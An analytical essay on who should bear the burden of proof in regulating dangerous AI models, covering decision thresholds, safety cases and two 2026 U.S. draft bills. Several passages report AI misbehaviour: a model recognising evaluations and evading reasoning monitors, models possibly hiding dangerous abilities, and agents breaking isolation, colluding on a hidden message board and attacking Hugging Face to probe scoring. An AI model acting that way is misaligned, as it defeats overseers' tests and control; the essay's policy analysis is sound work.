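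People disagree about how bad different errors are even in more familiar cases. Jellema describes a study by Scurich and John that asked about restraining patients in psychiatric hospitals. The median former patient thought one unnecessary restraint as bad as 141 failures to restrain someone who needed it, while the median doctor thought one such failure as bad as seven unnecessary restraints. Under Kaplan's formula, the threshold for restraining a patient would be over 99% based on the former patients' answer and 12.5% based on the doctors'. Developers and the people exposed to their products might well disagree as much.

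Jellema suggests estimating the costs of each error, working out the threshold, and revising the estimates if the result seems unreasonable. He tried this on an imaginary law for detaining repeat violent offenders for up to two years. He first assumed that failing to detain a dangerous person was ten times as bad as detaining a harmless one, and got a threshold of about 10%. This seemed far too low, so he made the two mistakes almost equally bad and got about 50%. The method comes close to choosing the threshold first, but it forces people to state their assumptions. Anyone who finds a 1% threshold for AI absurd has to say which of the two cost estimates is wrong.

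Yonatan Cale, who took part in an online debate about pausing AI, proposed that people stop arguing about who has the burden of proof and instead state their priors, the probabilities they assign before considering the evidence at hand. Cale complained that talk of burdens ends conversations, because it leaves one side with nothing to do, and that it hides the choice of what to compare AI to. People who expect AI to resemble other new technologies will start with a low probability of disaster, while those who compare it to an approaching meteor will start with a high one. Cale wanted them to argue openly about the comparison.

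The worked example supports him, because the starting probability can decide the case. After the model passes the better test, someone who started at 5% should release it, but someone who started at 20% still puts the risk at about 1.4% and should restrict it. However, people who agree on the prior can disagree about the costs, and one reader objected that anybody can declare a high prior. A regulator also has to reach a decision even if the two sides still disagree after months of argument, so the law must specify who loses in that case. Priors therefore cannot replace a burden of proof, although they are often a better thing to argue about first.

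### A right that does not depend on costs

The calculation treats a standard of proof as a way to reduce harm. On another reading, the presumption of innocence protects people's right not to be punished unless the state proves their guilt, even if punishing them without proof would reduce harm overall.

Ligertwood gives an example in which the two readings conflict. Police charge a man with burglary during a spate of similar crimes. The jurors might think that freeing a serial burglar would be disastrous, and that a wrongful conviction would do little harm to an unemployed man with a bad record and no family to support. Kaplan's formula would then let them convict on slight evidence, which the law does not allow. Ross observes in *The Philosophy of Legal Proof* that the same criminal standard applies to war crimes and petty theft. Tribe thought that mathematical methods would conflict with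 other important values even if they made trials more accurate.

In *Bayesian Decision Theory Can Guide Legal Factfinding*, Günther (2026) tries to keep the formula while protecting the accused. He counts only injustice as a cost and ignores benefits such as deterring other criminals. Both kinds of wrong verdict are unjust, but a wrongful conviction also punishes someone who does not deserve it, so it is always worse. The threshold therefore never falls below one half, however dangerous the defendant is.

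Hardly anyone would accept the same limit for AI, because a regulator would then have to allow the release of a model with a 49% chance of causing a catastrophe. The limit makes sense in Günther's account because a conviction leads to punishment, whereas making a company wait for a licence doesn't blame it for anything. Jellema similarly argues that cost calculations suit preventive measures better than they suit verdicts about past crimes, where guilt and desert matter.

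The people a model might harm can claim rights as well. Häggström compares a developer to a taxi driver who wants to jump an opening drawbridge to save five minutes, at a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car. Unlike the developer, the driver asks his passengers first. But hardly any large project could go ahead if everyone on Earth could veto risky ones, and majority approval would still expose some people to a risk they hadn't agreed to. Häggström would settle for democratic consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters are well informed about it.

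## Whether the burden can be met, and how draft laws divide it

The readers who thought Akash Wasil's proposal would ban AI argued that nobody knows what a proof of safety would look like. They expected a relaxed version of the rule to fail too. Officials might accept a six-thousand-page document that only companies with large compliance departments could produce, or they might ask for proof of something narrow and mostly unrelated to catastrophic risk, such as that a model never outputs a racial slur.

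Lawyers call a demand for impossible proof *probatio diabolica*, or "devil's proof". Medieval jurists used the term in property disputes. A man who had bought a field could prove he owned it only by proving that the seller had owned it, and the seller before that, and so on without end. Roman law eased the problem by making a good-faith possessor the owner after a fixed period. Courts can also reverse the burden of proof, or give the party who bears it a right to more information. Suppose a company holds a patent on a manufacturing process and cannot see whether a rival is using it. A court can presume that the rival is using the process unless the rival shows otherwise, or order the rival to disclose its records.

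Shifting the burden of proof from the developer to the critic is a poor remedy for AI, because the critic may find it just as hard to prove that an unreleased model is dangerous. A right to information would help the critic but not the developer, who already has the records. The developer struggles to prove that a model is "safe" because the word covers everything anyone might ever do with the model, so the natural remedy is to narrow the claim the developer must prove.

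### How a safety case works

People who want developers to bear the burden can reply that they are asking for evidence that meets a stated standard, and that other dangerous industries already work this way. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes the British rule that firms must make risks "as low as reasonably practicable". A firm may stop adding precautions once their cost is grossly disproportionate to the improvement in safety.

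Firms in these industries often present their evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Britain's nuclear industry formally adopted the method in 1965, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind now include it in their safety policies.

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) examines a safety case whose main claim is that deploying a model does not pose unacceptable cyber risk. This claim rests on two narrower ones, that the model would not help attackers carry out conventional attacks in any realistic setting, even without safeguards, and that it poses no risk of novel attacks. Each needs its own arguments and evidence, such as test results. A developer whose model has dangerous abilities can instead argue that safeguards will control it, or that it can be trusted not to use those abilities.

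Proving that there is "no risk" of novel attacks comes close to a devil's proof. A developer could claim instead, as Barrett, Fox and colleagues suggest, that the chance of cyber harm above a given size is at most a given percentage. This claim is weaker, but the developer can support it with more confidence, and a regulator can compare it directly with a threshold.

Even so, the evidence has to be very good. The same researchers analyzed a small fragment of the cyber case that had seven parts. They assumed that the parts were independent and that the argument would fail if any one of them failed. To be 95% confident in the fragment, they needed 99.3% confidence in every part (0.993 to the seventh power is about 0.95). With 95% confidence in each part, confidence in the fragment would be only about 70%. A developer can do better by supporting the same claim with separate arguments. If two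 independent arguments each have a 10% chance of being wrong, the chance that both are wrong is 1%.

Doubt about a safety case also does not mean the model is dangerous. Suppose experts initially put the chance that the chemistry model is dangerous at 5%, and the company's safety case has a 5% chance of being unsound. If the case is sound, the model is safe. If it is unsound, the original 5% estimate still applies, so the overall chance of danger is 0.25% (0.05 × 0.05), well below the 1% threshold from the earlier example. For someone who started at 20%, the result is 1%, exactly the threshold. These figures are somewhat low, because a dangerous model is probably more likely than a safe one to have an unsound safety case.

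### Reasons to distrust the evidence

The company that writes a safety case usually wants to release the model. An employee who has to argue that it is safe may look mainly for favourable evidence and stop once the argument seems complete. Feakins and colleagues cite a related complaint from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who thinks safety cases have bad "epistemic effects" and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Barrett, Fox and colleagues recommend bringing in outside challengers whose explicit job is to find flaws. In a criminal trial, the defence lawyer already has the job of attacking the prosecutor's case.

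Feakins and colleagues, who approach AI from safety engineering, make a more basic objection. They argue that AI safety cases mostly justify a release by reporting that the developer found nothing wrong at the end of development. Aircraft are safe to fly because engineers reduced the hazards throughout development, not merely because they didn't crash in tests. A safety case without that history risks becoming "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise that rubber-stamps the product. If they are right, testing a finished model is not enough to meet the burden. The developer also needs records of earlier decisions, such as what it did during training to limit the model's knowledge of weapons.

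A good safety case used to show that its writers understood the system. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) warn that this may no longer hold, because companies work under time pressure and AI can write a coherent safety case that no one at the company properly understands. They propose that decision-makers set out what they understand about the system and show that they can explain it, predict its behaviour and challenge the argument for its safety. They worked through the method for a fictional robotics company but had not yet tried its tests on decision-makers.

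Models may also recognise tests. The system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's November 2026 report on its safety tests, recorded more signs that the model could recognise when it was being evaluated. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. This makes a clean result less informative, though it doesn't show that the model hid a dangerous ability. In the earlier example, a clean result on a test with a 90% detection rate lowered the chance of danger from 20% to about 2%. If half of the dangerous models recognise the test and hide the ability, the detection rate falls to 45%, and a clean result lowers the chance only to about 12% (0.11 ÷ 0.91). Running more tests of the same kind would not help much, because a model that recognises one is likely to recognise the others.

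### Proving danger after the event

An incident in July 2026 illustrates a different problem for critics who have to prove danger. AI agents in one of OpenAI's cybersecurity evaluations broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. In August, METR, an independent evaluator, published its investigation of the agents' behaviour and reasoning. It found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation's scoring worked, rather than to steal the answers.

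These findings concern past events, the kind of "specific, knowable facts" for which the U.S. Supreme Court thought the criminal standard suitable. METR could establish them because the agents had already acted. A critic who predicted in June that hundreds of isolated agents would jointly attack another company would have had far weaker evidence. A law that requires proof this strong will often apply only after the harm has occurred. That delay is tolerable for a break-in but not for a nerve agent attack.

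The investigation is a good reason to start with a higher estimate of the risk from similar agents, especially if a developer claims that it can keep them isolated. But it doesn't prove that a later model is dangerous, so anyone who wanted to stop one would still need evidence about that model.

### Two American drafts

Two drafts from 2026 would let the U.S. government stop a model before it causes a catastrophe. One is the House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan sponsored as H.R. 9925. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records that the House referred it to two committees on July 23 and lists no further action as of September 9. Semafor reported that month that only a Senate bill still being prepared by Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune had a chance of passing before 2027.

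Under section 8 of the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". This is a present or impending risk that the model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve the model helping with a weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, all current U.S. bills use similarly high thresholds.

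The Secretary could issue a provisional order on a preliminary determination, before completing a technical assessment. The developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but the Secretary could skip this step if the danger left no time for it. The order would take effect as soon as the developer received it and would last up to 45 days. The developer would have 10 days to request a hearing, and the Secretary would have to hold it and decide within 30 days of the request. After upholding the order, the Secretary could issue a final order for 90 days and renew it any number of times, each time with a new finding based on current facts.

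At the hearing, the Secretary would have to share the information behind the order and show that "adequate evidence" supports it. The bill defines 22 terms, but not "adequate evidence". U.S. government purchasing rules use the same phrase for suspending a contractor and define it as enough information to support a reasonable belief. If that meaning applied here, the standard would be lower than a preponderance of the evidence.

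The summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) describes this as the Secretary's burden of justifying the order. But the burden is lighter than it sounds, because the Secretary also decides the hearing, either directly or through an officer the Secretary chooses. Apart from constitutional challenges, no court could review the order until it became final. A judge could then overturn it only if it was arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful. In *Salerno*, by contrast, the government had to convince a judge first, by clear and convincing evidence.

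Anthropic's draft would require Commerce to petition a federal court and show a foreseeable, imminent risk before blocking a model, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. Politico published the confidential text on October 16, 2026, after the company had circulated it in Congress. The casualty and damage thresholds are about the same as in the FRONTIER Act. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, reports that the court would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or independent evaluators, and would have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, users and the public.

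| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Interim rule | The Secretary can suspend the model at once | The model stays available until a court blocks it |
| Who must persuade whom | The Secretary must justify the order at a Commerce hearing, if the developer requests one | Commerce must persuade a federal court |
| What Commerce must show | "Adequate evidence" of an imminent catastrophic risk | A foreseeable, imminent risk of similar size; the court also considers the harm of blocking |
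| Length of an order | Up to 45 days, then renewable periods of up to 90 days | Hashim and Stanciuc report no fixed period |

Neither Hashim nor Stanciuc mentions a standard of proof in Anthropic's draft. Federal courts normally require a preponderance of the evidence in civil cases unless a statute sets another standard.

### Critics of Anthropic's draft and the company's answer

Hashim argues that Anthropic's draft could make it harder to stop a dangerous model than it is under existing law, partly because it would prevent state legislatures and courts from suspending models over catastrophic risks. The draft would let developers pay their own evaluators, as long as the payment did not depend on the result, and would not require evaluators to have a licence. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI expects evaluators to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits. This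 matters for the burden of proof because Commerce would probably rely on them for much of its evidence.

Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that the court must consider the harm of blocking a model but has no instruction to consider the harm of leaving it available. The threshold formula requires both harms. A court would have to find a risk of mass casualties before it considered the harm of blocking, so it could hardly ignore the danger altogether. But the wording could still lead a judge to treat a risk to 51 people and a risk to millions alike, and then count only the harm of blocking.

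*Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a reply to the critics from Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs. Cimino wrote that the power to halt a model is substantial, so courts should apply "a meaningful standard" to guard against abuse. He wanted courts to act quickly in emergencies, as they can with urgent workplace or chemical hazards, and accepted that the bar must not be so high that the government never uses the power. He promised to revise the wording on state laws and said the company was open to discussing the rest.

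Mowshowitz replies that ordinary workplace dangers are a poor comparison, because a mistake with advanced AI may be impossible to undo. He notes that even in workplace safety, officials can get a temporary court order without first notifying the employer. He wants the government to take the model down first and the developer to get a quick challenge in court afterwards. The FRONTIER Act provides for immediate suspension, but the developer might wait more than a month for a judge.

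Anthropic had asked for stronger powers in June. In its framework for advanced AI, it asked Congress for a law letting officials stop or postpone the release of a model that could cause a catastrophe (Quartz, 2026). Hashim thinks the company's experience as a target of the executive branch shaped the later draft. In December, chief executive Dario Amodei said he had not read the text and that the team had gone beyond its intended task, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text*.

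### One worrying test result under both drafts

Suppose the company has released its chemistry model, and an outside evaluator then finds that the model sometimes gives useful advice on making a nerve agent. The company replies that the testers were trained chemists who filled in the gaps in the model's advice. Experts put the chance that the model could help an amateur at 30%.

Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary could suspend the model that day if there was no time for notice. If the company requested a hearing on day 10, the Secretary would have until day 40 to decide. A final order on day 40 would run until day 130 unless the Secretary lifted or renewed it. The company could ask a court to review the order, but the model would stay suspended during the case unless the judge decided otherwise.

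Under Anthropic's draft, the evaluator would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk to the Commerce Department. Officials would then have to prepare a petition, and the company could keep selling the model until the court ruled. The company could also ask the judge to consider the loss to researchers who use the model to develop medicines.

Whether a 30% chance is enough depends on what Commerce has to prove. If it must show that the model probably has the dangerous ability, it loses under a preponderance standard. If it needs to show only a material risk, it could win, because a 30% chance of helping an amateur make a nerve agent is arguably a material risk. The FRONTIER Act defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk", and Anthropic (2026) used the same words in its June framework. Under either draft, the "imminent" requirement could be harder to meet, because Commerce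 would need some reason to think the danger was present or impending.

If there is a 30% chance that a model is dangerous, the threshold formula favours immediate suspension as long as pausing a safe model would do less than about 43% of the harm of leaving a dangerous one available (0.3 ÷ 0.7). A few weeks of delayed research and lost sales are unlikely to do 43% as much harm as a nerve agent attack. The best argument for going to court first is therefore the risk of abuse. An official who can suspend any model on a preliminary determination can also threaten a company for political reasons, and no judge would check the evidence for weeks. Congress could reduce the risks of both an attack and abuse by allowing an immediate suspension that expires within days unless a judge extends it.

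### Two cases under existing law

The June 2026 export-control order against Anthropic shows that the government can already act before any public test of its reasons. The FRONTIER Act would make section 8 the only route for federal restrictions based substantially on imminent catastrophic risk. A similar order on that ground would therefore be unenforceable, though one based on other national security concerns might still be valid. Anthropic's draft is less clear. Stanciuc reports that under it no other agency or official could suspend a model, while Cimino said that it would not replace export controls or other national security powers.

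In November 2026, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, seeking to block further development of the most advanced models. Claims Journal reported that the nonprofits rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite company leaders' own warnings that the technology could threaten humanity. As plaintiffs, the nonprofits bear the burden of proof, and the companies can continue their work unless a judge orders them to stop. The warnings help show that the companies knew of the risk, but they do not establish which business practice is unlawful or how likely it is to cause harm. If the suit gets far enough, the nonprofits can use discovery to request the companies' internal test results.
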